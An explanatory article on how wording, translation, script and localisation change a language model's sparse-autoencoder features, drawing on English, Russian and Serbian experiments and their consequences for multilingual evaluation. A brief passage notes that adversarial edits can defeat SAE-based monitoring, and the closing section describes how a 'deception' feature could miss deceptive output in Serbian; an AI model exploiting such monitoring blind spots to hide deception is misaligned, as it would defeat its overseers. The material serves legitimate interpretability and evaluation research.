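# How prompt wording, translation and localisation change a language model's internal features, and what this means for multilingual evaluation

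## Prompts, internal features and the ways a prompt can vary

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation one piece at a time. Companies train most of these models mainly on English, but people use them in many other languages. To measure how well a model does in each language, researchers run it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. They often make a benchmark for a new language by translating an English one, so each question has one wording per language. If a model scores 80% in English and 65% in Swahili, people would naturally conclude that it is worse at the task in Swahili.

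That conclusion is justified only if the score depends on the language and not much on the translator's wording. To test this, some researchers compare a model's answers to different versions of a question, and others compare the numbers inside the model while it processes those versions. The two kinds of measurement can disagree, and explaining why requires some technical background.

### What there is to measure inside a model

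A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful". The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each of which does computation on the previous layer's output. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. Layers also move information between tokens, so the hidden state for "bank" differs after "river" and after "savings". After the final layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

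Single numbers in these lists are hard to interpret. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, recall a small model in which one number responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns in the whole hidden state that tend to occur with one recognisable property of the text, such as a plural noun. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rewrite each hidden state as a sum:

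hidden state = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Each v is the fixed pattern of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature in this hidden state, and b is a constant. Training pushes nearly all the f values to zero. Qian and Scherrer (2026) applied SAEs to Gemma-3-4B in *Language Defaults Before Content*, and only about 100 to 150 of some 262,000 features were above zero at a time. The features above zero are the active feature set. The error term is whatever the features don't capture, and it is sometimes large.

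An SAE identifies its features only by number. A language model then writes a label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it most. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* by asking another model to predict, from the label alone, whether a feature would be active in a new sentence. The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the labels deserve only limited trust.

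A direction is also a pattern in hidden-state space, but researchers usually get it by subtracting one hidden state from another. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) gives the example of subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love". Steering means adding a multiple of the result to the hidden state while the model runs, which should push the text toward love. A probe only reads hidden states. It is a simple classifier trained to tell from them whether, say, a sentence is in the past tense. Brinkmann and colleagues found that some features with a strong effect on their probes had no similar effect on the text the model wrote, so a model can hold information that has little effect on its output.

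### One question in six forms

Serbian is convenient for an illustration, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet.

| Form | Example | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Emily buys 3 pies for Thanksgiving dinner. Each pie costs $12. How much does she spend? | |
| Reworded | For Thanksgiving dinner, Emily gets three pies at $12 apiece. What is the total cost? | Wording |
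| Literally translated | Emili kupuje 3 pite za večeru povodom Dana zahvalnosti. Svaka pita košta 12 dolara. Koliko će potrošiti? | Language, and the wording with it |
| In another script | Емили купује 3 пите за вечеру поводом Дана захвалности. Свака пита кошта 12 долара. Колико ће потрошити? | Language, wording and script (against the row above, script alone) |
| Localised | Jelena kupuje 3 torte za slavu. Svaka torta košta 1.200 dinara. Koliko će potrošiti? (Jelena buys 3 cakes for her family's saint's day, at 1,200 dinars each.) | Language, wording, cultural references and part of the meaning |
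| Country stated | I live in Serbia. Emily buys 3 pies for Thanksgiving dinner. Each pie costs $12. How much does she spend? | One added fact about the user; the question keeps its wording |

The categories are less distinct than they look in the table. A Serbian *pita* is usually a pastry of thin filled sheets, so even the literal translation refers to a slightly different food. Stating the country doesn't affect the answer to this sum, but it can change the correct answer to a question about the usual colour of a pumpkin.

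Localisation is hard because changing the currency can make a price unrealistic, while correcting the price changes the arithmetic. If 12 dollars becomes 12 dinars, the calculation stays the same, but a pie now costs roughly twelve US cents. If the price is converted to something a Serbian baker might charge, the model has to multiply 3 by 1,200 instead of by 12. In *Bridging the Culture Gap*, Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025) kept the numbers. In one of their problems, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% monthly interest. The literal Swahili translation keeps these details, while in the localised version Camari owes Julani 100 shillings. They allowed only one currency per problem to avoid conversion errors, and changed only names, organisations and currencies because swapping foods and animals tended to produce sentences that made little sense in context. Even with these precautions, GPT-4o-mini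 scored up to 9% lower on the localised problems than on the literal translations.

Less cautious localisation changes more. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, define localisation as changing the culturally meaningful references while preserving the mathematical structure. They audited three leading models, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each adapted 60 English word problems into seven languages of India, Pakistan and Italy. Some outputs gave Bengali-speaking pupils in India prices in Bangladeshi taka, or turned an Easter egg hunt into an Eid activity. The models tended to replace names, foods and currencies but leave other American references, such as the system of school grades, unchanged. All three chose the same substitution in only 33.5% of cases. A localised question is therefore one of many possible versions, and two competent localisers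 could produce noticeably different tests.

Human translators, too, often apply such changes inconsistently, according to cApStAn's *General Adaptation and Translation Notes*, guidance for people who prepare international school tests. A new currency has to appear throughout the text, the questions and any illustration, and a test for a country that uses decimal commas needs them in every number. If a problem gives amounts in dinars but asks for the total in dollars, the inconsistency unintentionally makes it harder.

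### Internal change, answer change and score change

Suppose a researcher runs a model on two versions of a thousand questions. The internal features, the answers to individual questions and the average score may each differ between the runs. Treating evidence of one of these differences as evidence of another is easy to do but usually a mistake.

Rewording questions can change many of a model's answers without changing its score, because the change in score is only (gained − lost) / total. If the model loses 120 questions that it had right and gains 120 that it had wrong, 240 answers have changed but the score is the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured both the change in score and the changes in individual results for 13 models on four benchmarks. They used rewordings that they had checked for equivalence and switched off randomness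 in the models' output. Average accuracy typically changed by 5 points or less, but many individual results changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on the original wording as by majority vote across the rewordings, yet 23.12% of the questions were right by one measure and wrong by the other.

Faghih and colleagues attribute this to errors that cancel out, which is probably only part of the explanation. On factual questions they graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a switch from a wrong answer to no answer cannot affect accuracy. On SimpleQA, a harder factual set, the same model was right about 1% of the time, yet its grade changed on 21.83% of questions. Nearly all of those changes must be switches between answering wrongly and declining to answer, which a user would notice.

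Scores also depend on the grader, so they can change even when the model's answers don't. In Serbian notation, "3.600" means three thousand six hundred, but a grading script written for English may read it as 3.6. An AI judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) may also be less reliable in one language than in another.

Internal changes are even less closely linked to changes in the model's answers. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on six rewrites of each of 399 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly. Of the 2,394 rewrites, 193 (8.06%) led to a wrong answer. Some rewrites changed the meaning of the question. An AI-assisted audit of a sample rejected three of the six types of rewrite, but the failure rate among the pairs that passed was similar, at 8.60%. Whether an answer changes depends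 partly on its margin, which is the right option's lead over the runner-up, so a shift that reverses a near-tie can leave a confident answer unchanged.

The direction of the shift also matters. For 72 failed rewrites, Hu and colleagues moved the last token's hidden state at a late layer halfway back toward its value under the original wording, and 51.4% of the answers became correct again. Random shifts of the same size corrected 2.78%. The distance between two hidden states is, on its own, a weak guide to whether the answers differ. When Hu and colleagues compared a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question, the failed one had moved the hidden state further in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

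*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case of internal change without visible effect. In its tests, Claude models had to write a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the word was detectable inside the model, but it faded to its normal level by the final layer and had effectively no influence on the text.

The reverse, a changed answer with unchanged features, is strictly impossible if the model always picks its most probable token, because something inside the model must differ. The features can still appear unchanged to a researcher, since they look at one layer, often at one token, and through an SAE that reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly. Qian and Scherrer scored how faithfully their SAEs reconstructed the hidden state, with 1 for a perfect copy. The scores were 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma-3-4B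 and only 0.26 to 0.55 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With SAEs as inaccurate as those for Llama, identical sets of active features would be weak evidence that the hidden states were alike.

### What models share across languages

Translating a prompt leaves some of the model's internal state unchanged. Brinkmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and of Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each grammatical concept in each language, such as gender in French, they trained a probe and identified the 32 features that most influenced it. Across languages, up to 50% of the features in the combined lists were shared, and one feature ranked among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

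Overlap alone might be a coincidence of labelling, so they also intervened on the features. Switching off those shared by at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%. Steering with a single shared feature often changed the tense, number or gender in a translation, but it failed for some concepts and sometimes produced garbled text. This is good evidence that languages share features, but it covers only grammar and comes from one layer, and even the highest overlap leaves half the combined list unshared.

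Andrylie and colleagues examined every layer of a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, in 15 languages. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, while features specific to one language were mostly in the middle to late layers. They found only 540 single-language features among about two million, but their criteria were strict. For example, a feature had to be active in at least 98% of a language's sample texts. The location of these features is therefore more informative than their number.

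Representations shared across languages can still be closer to English than to other languages. Schut and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an unfinished hidden state to see which word it is closest to. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, its hidden states passed through "water", "lake" and "sun" before it produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Small grammatical words such as *du* mostly did not pass through English. In Mandarin, where spelling cannot cause a word to be mistaken for an English one, 71% of the words that Gemma-2-27B generated passed through an English equivalent, compared with 41% for the more multilingual Aya-23-35B.

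Schut and colleagues conclude that these models make key decisions in a space closest to English. Brinkmann and colleagues instead describe the shared space as one of concepts, with a likely bias toward the way English handles them. The logit lens alone cannot show which description is right, because it only returns words. Even a language-neutral idea of water would come out as some word, and in a model trained mostly on English that word would plausibly be "water". A steering experiment by Schut and colleagues is stronger evidence of a bias toward English. If the space were neutral, directions built from any language should steer about equally well, but English ones generally worked best, even for output in other languages. They could also blend the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch without much loss of accuracy, which suggests that the two languages share a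 core representation of the fact. A shared space with a bias toward English fits all of these results.

Qian and Scherrer also describe the order of events. They collected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the last token's hidden state at a single layer from the successful run into the failing one and checked what changed. As a control, they copied the state from a run on a different sentence, which could not supply the right content.

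Copying a state before layer 15 of Gemma-3-4B had almost no effect. At layers 15 and 16, copying a state from a run into English switched the output to English, and a state from the wrong sentence worked just as well. Copying began to transfer content at layer 17. On a reading-comprehension test, copying the state from the same question in a stronger language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with states from other questions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of a particular language other than English mostly came later, around layer 24. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same sequence at layers 18, 19 and 28, and Llama-3.1-8B at layers 13, 14 and 24, although the first two steps were not clearly separate in Llama. Because the method edits one token at one layer, it shows when information becomes usable at that token, and the model may well have computed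 it earlier and elsewhere.

Their SAE results are a reason for caution when counting features. Copying whole hidden states put 76–97% of Gemma's outputs into English, but no set of SAE features they tried had any such effect. For close relatives such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, 50 features captured over 90% of the difference between the two languages at layers 24 and 25, but changing those features at the last token did not switch the output language. So the number of active features shared by two versions of a prompt will depend on the layer, and is likely to fall toward the end of the model, where the output language takes shape. The model may still represent the same content in both languages when the count there is low.

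## Do features respond to reworded English text?

Two versions of a prompt in different languages nearly always differ in wording too. Researchers therefore need to know how much rewording alone changes the active features before they attribute a change to the language, and this is easiest to measure in English.

Researchers usually study a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but this doesn't show whether the feature still responds when a text is reworded. If those texts are all about trains, the feature may still be inactive on most other texts about trains. Turner, Jermyn and Batson looked for such cases in a 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to concepts that Anthropic had earlier matched to features of Claude 3 Sonnet. The matched features were mostly inactive, even in highly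 relevant passages. The brain-science feature was inactive throughout a passage on why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, and the tourist-attraction feature was inactive throughout one on Angkor Wat.

### Precise features and complete features

A feature is precise if its supposed property is present whenever the feature is active, and complete if the feature is active whenever the property is present. Statisticians call these precision and recall, while Turner and colleagues call them specificity and sensitivity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures both using artificial hidden states built from known features, so the results can be checked against the true features. In a real model, precision is easy to estimate because a researcher only has to read the texts on which the feature is active, but completeness is harder because the researcher has to find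 the texts on which it should have been active.

As an invented example, suppose a feature has the label "late trains", and a researcher writes ten sentences that all mean that the morning train was late. The feature is active on six of them, such as "The morning train was late" and "Our train ran late this morning". It is inactive on these four:

- The morning train didn't arrive on time.
- This morning's train pulled in behind schedule.
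- The 8:15 turned up at 8:40.
- There was a delay to the morning train.

If the feature is also inactive on every text about something else, its precision is 100% (6/6) and its sensitivity is 60% (6/10). If all features behaved this way, two equivalent prompts with 100 active features each would share about 60, and the other 40 in each prompt would look like a difference in content.

The interpretability score from a label test like the one by Andrylie and colleagues would probably not reveal the problem. The test typically mixes texts that activate the feature with texts picked at random. Sentences about late trains are so rare that the random texts will almost never include one of the four misses, and the label will still get an excellent score.

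### Measuring sensitivity without a label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples. They deliberately leave labels out of the measurement. If the feature in the invented example actually tracks the word "late" near a mention of a train, the four misses would result from a label that was too broad. When they added automatic labels to their procedure, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

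For each feature, they collect 15 snippets that activate it from 2 million tokens of text. Ten are the strongest examples, and five are sampled with weighting by strength. Each snippet is the activating token with ten tokens on either side. They then show GPT-4.1-mini the snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that keep what the snippets have in common and vary only in the ways the snippets do. They run the original model on ten new texts, and the share that activates the feature is its sensitivity.

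One feature is active on text about watermelons. Its snippets mention a $600 Densuke watermelon and Oklahoma's state vegetable, and the new texts include a sorbet recipe and one about a pregnancy craving. The new texts also involve watermelon but say quite different things from the snippets, so the test is broader than rewording in the strict sense.

Tian and colleagues kept only features with at least 15 snippets, at least 90% of which still activated the feature when cut out of their original context. Without the second requirement, a feature might fail to activate on a reworded snippet only because the context was missing. The two filters removed 51% of the features in the narrowest of their large SAEs and 79% in the widest. The remaining features are probably simpler than average.

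The method works only if the new texts resemble the old ones, so human raters compared 102 texts with snippets that activate a feature, without knowing where each text came from. The set included 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real activating texts, and 16 texts written for some other feature. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the snippets, compared with 83% of the real ones, and judged only one failed text unrelated. They rated all 16 texts for other features as weakly related or unrelated. The sample is small and covers only features with high interpretability scores, and at least one author was among the raters. Still, the raters could barely tell the failed texts from the real ones, which is good evidence that most of the failures were cases where a feature did not respond to similar text.

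Some misses probably come from the test itself. About 30% of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before the word that should have activated the feature, and these texts failed more often than the rest.

### How many features have low sensitivity

The most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of these had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Tian and colleagues say that "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity. That word seems too strong for 6%, although the filters had already removed four-fifths of the sample, including features that failed on their own shortened snippets.

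The interpretability score did little to identify features with low sensitivity, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24. How often a feature is active did not help, with a correlation of −0.06.

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 SAEs on the same layer, with widths (total numbers of features) from 65,000 to a million. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for the narrowest SAEs and 0.85 to 0.87 for the widest, so features missed, on average, about one similar text in 14 at the narrowest width and one in 7 at the widest. Sensitivity still fell with width after they reweighted the features to give every SAE the same mix of common and rare ones. They report the same trend for seven designs of smaller SAE, but the effect there looks slight, since an appendix table gives averages of about 0.98 after filtering at every width from 4,000 to 65,000.

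### Tests with true rewordings

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to reword short English passages, then checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. They trained their own SAEs, mainly on GPT-2 small, a very old model. These were TopK SAEs, which score every feature, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero.

Features that were active on at least half of all hidden states nearly always stayed active after the text was reworded. Those active on 0.5% to 5% of hidden states stayed active 65.0% of the time in an SAE with 3,072 features and 58.5% of the time in one with 12,288.

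That looks like the width effect again, but the wider SAE also had a k of 128 instead of 32. When Huang and colleagues varied width and k separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while width made almost no difference. In a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, quadrupling the width at a fixed k lowered the rate only from 67.2% to 64.7%. Width therefore seems to matter less than Tian and colleagues' results suggest.

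The two papers disagree more directly about the number of active features. Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more features active at once had higher average sensitivity, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found for rare features. The results may differ because the two papers counted different features. Tian and colleagues accepted features active on as few as 15 of 2 million tokens, far rarer than any in Huang and colleagues' "rare" group.

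Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to near-ties between features at the cutoff. In one case, GPT-4o reworded "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers". One rare feature fell from 128th, the lowest rank the SAE keeps, to 155th, so the SAE set it to zero. In general, the one-eighth of selected features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the one-eighth farthest from it.

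They also tried to fix this by adding a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. On new texts, it raised the survival rate of rare features in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and zero in Gemma-2-9B, where fewer features sit near the cutoff. So near-ties are probably only part of the explanation.

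These percentages vary with the texts, features and model, so none of them is a general miss rate for English. The same GPT-2 SAEs scored 58.5% on one collection of rewordings and 46.7% on another, while rare features in the Qwen model survived more than 90% of the time. Huang and colleagues also averaged the hidden states across each text's tokens before applying the SAE, which is an unusual input for a network trained on single tokens. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used only the last token of each sentence in the much larger Gemma-3-27B, and found that content features missed an English rewording 7.3% to 14.8% of the time, depending on the layer.

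### What a miss can mean

When a feature doesn't fire on reworded text because it falls just below the SAE's cutoff, the miss is an error in the SAE. The hidden state may have changed very little, and the model may still represent the property about as strongly as before.

A feature can also miss text because a neighbouring feature has come to include its pattern. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues called this absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "mammal" feature and a "pig" feature. But training penalises active features, and the SAE can use one fewer by adding the "mammal" pattern to the "pig" feature. It then reconstructs the hidden state just as well with "pig" alone, and "mammal" is active only for other mammals. Chanin and colleagues proved for a simplified case that this lowers the training loss. The gaps can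 be hard to predict. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%.

With absorption, the SAE as a whole still captures the property, but someone watching only the "mammal" feature would think it had disappeared. Turner and colleagues found a likely case of such sharing. Another feature tended to be active near the word "brain", often where the brain-science feature was not, but they could not explain all the missed passages this way.

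The third possibility is that the model itself represents the two texts differently. If a feature tracks the word "late", it should be inactive on "behind schedule". Huang and colleagues accept that some of their rare features may encode vocabulary or grammar that rewording changes.

Context can also change a word's features even when the word stays the same. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in an otherwise fixed sentence, examining only the features active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically deactivated 20% to 60% of these features, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and the losses grew with the number of adjectives.

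Absorption is probably not the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar losses. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. The model probably represented those properties at first and then stopped, which would make part of the loss a real change in the model. Adding an adjective also changes the meaning slightly, so these figures don't measure how often features miss reworded text with the same meaning. They do show that even a mild edit can replace a large share of the active features.

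Counting how often a feature fails to activate does not show which of these causes is responsible. If the hidden states for the two wordings are nearly identical but the active features differ, the difference more likely comes from the SAE. If the hidden states also differ, a probe for the property can show whether the model still represents it under both wordings. Checking which features became active in place of the missing ones would help identify absorption.

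The results above concern ordinary edits. For deliberately chosen edits, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that current SAEs are not robust enough to monitor a model reliably. Features can also change too little. According to *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), changing a number in a text can leave the SAE features almost unchanged even when the number matters for the task, so two prompts with nearly the same active features may still need different answers.

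## One sentence in English, Russian and two Serbian scripts

A translation changes the language, the wording and often the alphabet at once. If two translations activate different features, a researcher can't tell which change was responsible. Serbian is written in two alphabets, so a researcher can change the alphabet alone. *Analysis of the South Slavic Scripts by Run-Length Features* (2015) describes Serbian as the only standard language in Europe that fully uses two scripts at the same time.

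Each Serbian Cyrillic letter corresponds to one Latin letter or pair of letters, so *воз* and *voz* are the same word, meaning "train". Converting Cyrillic to Latin is therefore mechanical. The reverse is also mechanical, except in a few words such as *injekcija*, where *nj* stands for two Cyrillic letters instead of the usual one.

The model nevertheless receives quite different tokens for each version. In the data Karne used, the average sentence took 45 tokens in Serbian Cyrillic, 39.5 in Serbian Latin and 26.3 in English. The two Serbian versions should share few active features if those features depend mainly on spelling, but should have the same ones if they depend mainly on meaning.

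### The texts and the checks

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a public collection of the same sentences in many languages. Roughly equal numbers came from news, textbooks and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. The study also used a rewording of each version and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts.

Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the English sentences and translated the rewordings into Russian and Serbian Cyrillic. A letter-by-letter conversion of the Cyrillic produced the Serbian Latin. Native speakers then checked whether each rewording kept the meaning and sounded natural, and rewrote those that failed. They corrected 12 of the 300 English rewordings, 28 of the Russian and 88 of the Serbian. The two Serbian checkers agreed on only 77% of the sentences they both judged. Most of their disagreements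 were about whether a borderline sentence needed a small fix.

The main model was Gemma-3-27B. At each layer, Karne applied an SAE with about 16,000 features to the hidden state of the text's last token and recorded which features were active. At layer 31, the average text had 22.4 active features.

### How much of the active feature set survives

The measure of similarity is Jaccard overlap, the number of features active for both texts divided by the number active for at least one of them:

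J = shared / (active in A + active in B − shared)

The overlap ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. A lost feature is usually replaced by a new one, and both count in the denominator, so the overlap falls faster than the number of shared features. If two texts have 15 active features each and share 12, there are 18 different features in total and the overlap is 12/18, or 0.67. If they share 11, it is 11/19, or 0.58. An overlap of 0.63 therefore means that about 11 or 12 of the 15 are shared.

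The table gives the averages for Gemma-3-27B, with the last column converting each one into the same invented case of 15 features per text.

| What differs between the texts | Mean Jaccard overlap | Features shared, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 | 12.7 |
| Wording | 0.63 | 11.6 |
| Language | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| Language, script and wording | 0.39 | 8.4 |
| Everything, including the meaning | 0.13 | 3.5 |

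Rewording a sentence changed more features than respelling every word in another alphabet. This matters for any comparison between languages that uses one prompt in each. If an English prompt and its Serbian translation share 10 of 15 features, the five lost features should not all be attributed to the change of language, since rewording a sentence within one language already removes three or four.

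Only part of the 0.73 overlap comes from shared meaning, because unrelated texts in the same language also have features in common. Karne's smaller pilot, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), compared 30 sentences across five sizes of Gemma 3, using different SAEs. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts had an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences and 0.58 for the same Serbian sentence in both scripts.

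The pilot also suggests that larger models depend less on script. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between the two spellings of a sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. In the smallest model, shared meaning therefore added only about 0.08 to the overlap.

Reading only the last token probably affects all these figures. Most sentences of this kind end in a full stop, which is the same token in every variant. Its hidden state can carry information about the whole sentence, but some of its features may reflect only the punctuation, which would raise the overlap even for unrelated texts. When Karne averaged over all tokens instead, the order of script, wording and language stayed the same, but the values varied erratically between layers.

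Differences in token count seem to matter little, explaining about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two Serbian scripts. The order of the results also held with wider SAEs, in Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B, and in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average overlap after changing the script was 0.48 instead of 0.73. The order is therefore better established than the numbers, which depend on the model and the SAE.

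The averages also don't show how overlap changed with depth. When language, script and wording all differed, the overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. This fits the finding by Andrylie and colleagues that widely shared features are mostly in the early to middle layers.

### Whether a label still holds in Serbian

Overlap is measured across a whole set of features, but researchers often rely on the label of a single one. Karne therefore tested whether a feature with a label such as "mice" is still active when a sentence about mice appears in another language or script. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that describes SAE features, and covered features in four layers of Gemma-3-27B.

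For each sentence, Karne selected the features active on both the English original and the Russian rewording. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then sorted the features' labels, and Karne kept only those features whose labels described a topic or meaning. This removed a third of the labels, mainly ones about spelling, formatting or particular tokens. At layer 53, the deepest of the four, the filtering left 555 features and 1,392 feature-sentence pairs.

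A miss is a pair in which the feature is inactive on another version of the same sentence. The miss rate is the percentage of pairs that are misses.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

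The same features were inactive on unrelated sentences 77% to 96% of the time, so they do respond to something about the original sentence, and they usually still do so in Serbian. But at layer 53, averaged over the two scripts, they were inactive on the Serbian versions about four times as often as on reworded English, though only about twice as often as on Russian.

The smaller Gemma models showed the same order at their deepest tested layers. In the 12B model, the miss rate was 27.9% for Serbian Latin and 37.3% for Serbian Cyrillic. In the 1B model, the rates were 49.4% and 58.2%.

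Poor translations are unlikely to explain the Serbian misses. The rates in the table come from the original FLORES+ sentences, and the Serbian rewordings gave similar rates. Even among rewordings that the checkers accepted unchanged, the features missed 19.4% in Latin script and 23.9% in Cyrillic, averaged over the four layers.

However, the selection method probably exaggerates the difference between English and Serbian. Every selected feature had already been active on the English original and the Russian rewording of the same sentence. The English and Russian tests then measured only whether it was also active on another wording in the same language. Features did not have to be active in Serbian to be selected, and a feature that responded to the topic only in Serbian could not be selected. If Karne had selected features active in Serbian and Russian, the miss rate for English might well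 have been higher than 7.3%.

This objection doesn't apply to the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since the selection used no Serbian text. It used one text in Latin letters and one in Cyrillic, so neither alphabet had an obvious advantage. At layer 16 the scripts had nearly the same miss rate, but at layer 53 the rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Cyrillic also had the higher rate in every group of topics. The two texts in each pair differ only in script, so this is the study's strongest evidence that a feature can depend on how a concept is written.

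Evidence from other languages also points to a larger effect of script in later layers. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same Hindi and Arabic sentences in native script and in Latin letters. The average hidden states for the two scripts became less similar with depth, and a probe could tell the scripts apart almost perfectly in the later layers.

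Karne suggests that features work best on the forms most common in the training data. English accounts for roughly 40–45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate put about 70% of Serbian web text in Latin script. The miss rates follow this order, but four forms of text are too few to establish the cause, and Google hasn't described the model's training mix precisely enough to settle it. The test also covers only three languages, two of them closely related, so the rates for Serbian are weak evidence about a language such as Swahili or Korean.

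### Why features miss

In one clear failure, a layer 40 feature labelled "mice" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes, but inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Another feature, labelled "airport", was inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about the airport in Timbuktu.

In many other misses, the sentence does not clearly contain the labelled concept. A feature labelled "news and politics" missed the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about suspected bird flu in Croatia and Denmark, which has little to do with politics. Karne inspected 60 misses. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of them, but the labelled concept was clearly present in the missed sentence in only 42% and at least partly present in 58%.

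In the remaining 42%, the feature had been active in English and Russian for a reason the label didn't mention. These cases still show that the feature behaves differently in Serbian, but not that it fails to respond to the concept in its label. One person made all 60 judgements and could see which script each miss came from, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that the 34.6% miss rate overstates how often a correctly labelled concept goes undetected.

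Some misses may also come from the SAE's cutoff, as with rewordings in English. At layer 31, the typical active feature was at 1.67 times the cutoff, and 11.6% of active features were within 10% of it. Karne takes this as evidence that the active features are genuinely active, which seems right for most of them. But only 9.2% of features failed to activate on reworded English at that layer, so features close to the cutoff could account for many of those misses. They seem less likely to account for all the misses in Serbian, which were more than twice as common.

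A more general feature might also be active in place of the missing one. If "mice" is inactive on the Cyrillic sentence, "animals" or "medical research" may still be active, and the model may have lost little or none of the content. Karne raises this possibility but didn't check which features appeared instead. The study also didn't test whether the model understood the Serbian Cyrillic sentences less well, so a missing feature shouldn't count as a model error.

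### Relying on a label during an audit

Suppose an auditor monitors a feature labelled "deception" to find out whether a model behaves deceptively. The auditor has found the label accurate on English texts. If the feature is active less often in Serbian, the auditor might conclude that the model is more honest in Serbian, when the feature is just less sensitive to deception in that language.

The averages at layer 53 give an idea of how large the error could be. If the feature was active on 1,000 passages in both English and Russian, it would be inactive on about 73 of them after rewording in English, about 256 in Serbian Latin and about 346 in Serbian Cyrillic. The auditor could not learn of this difference from the label.

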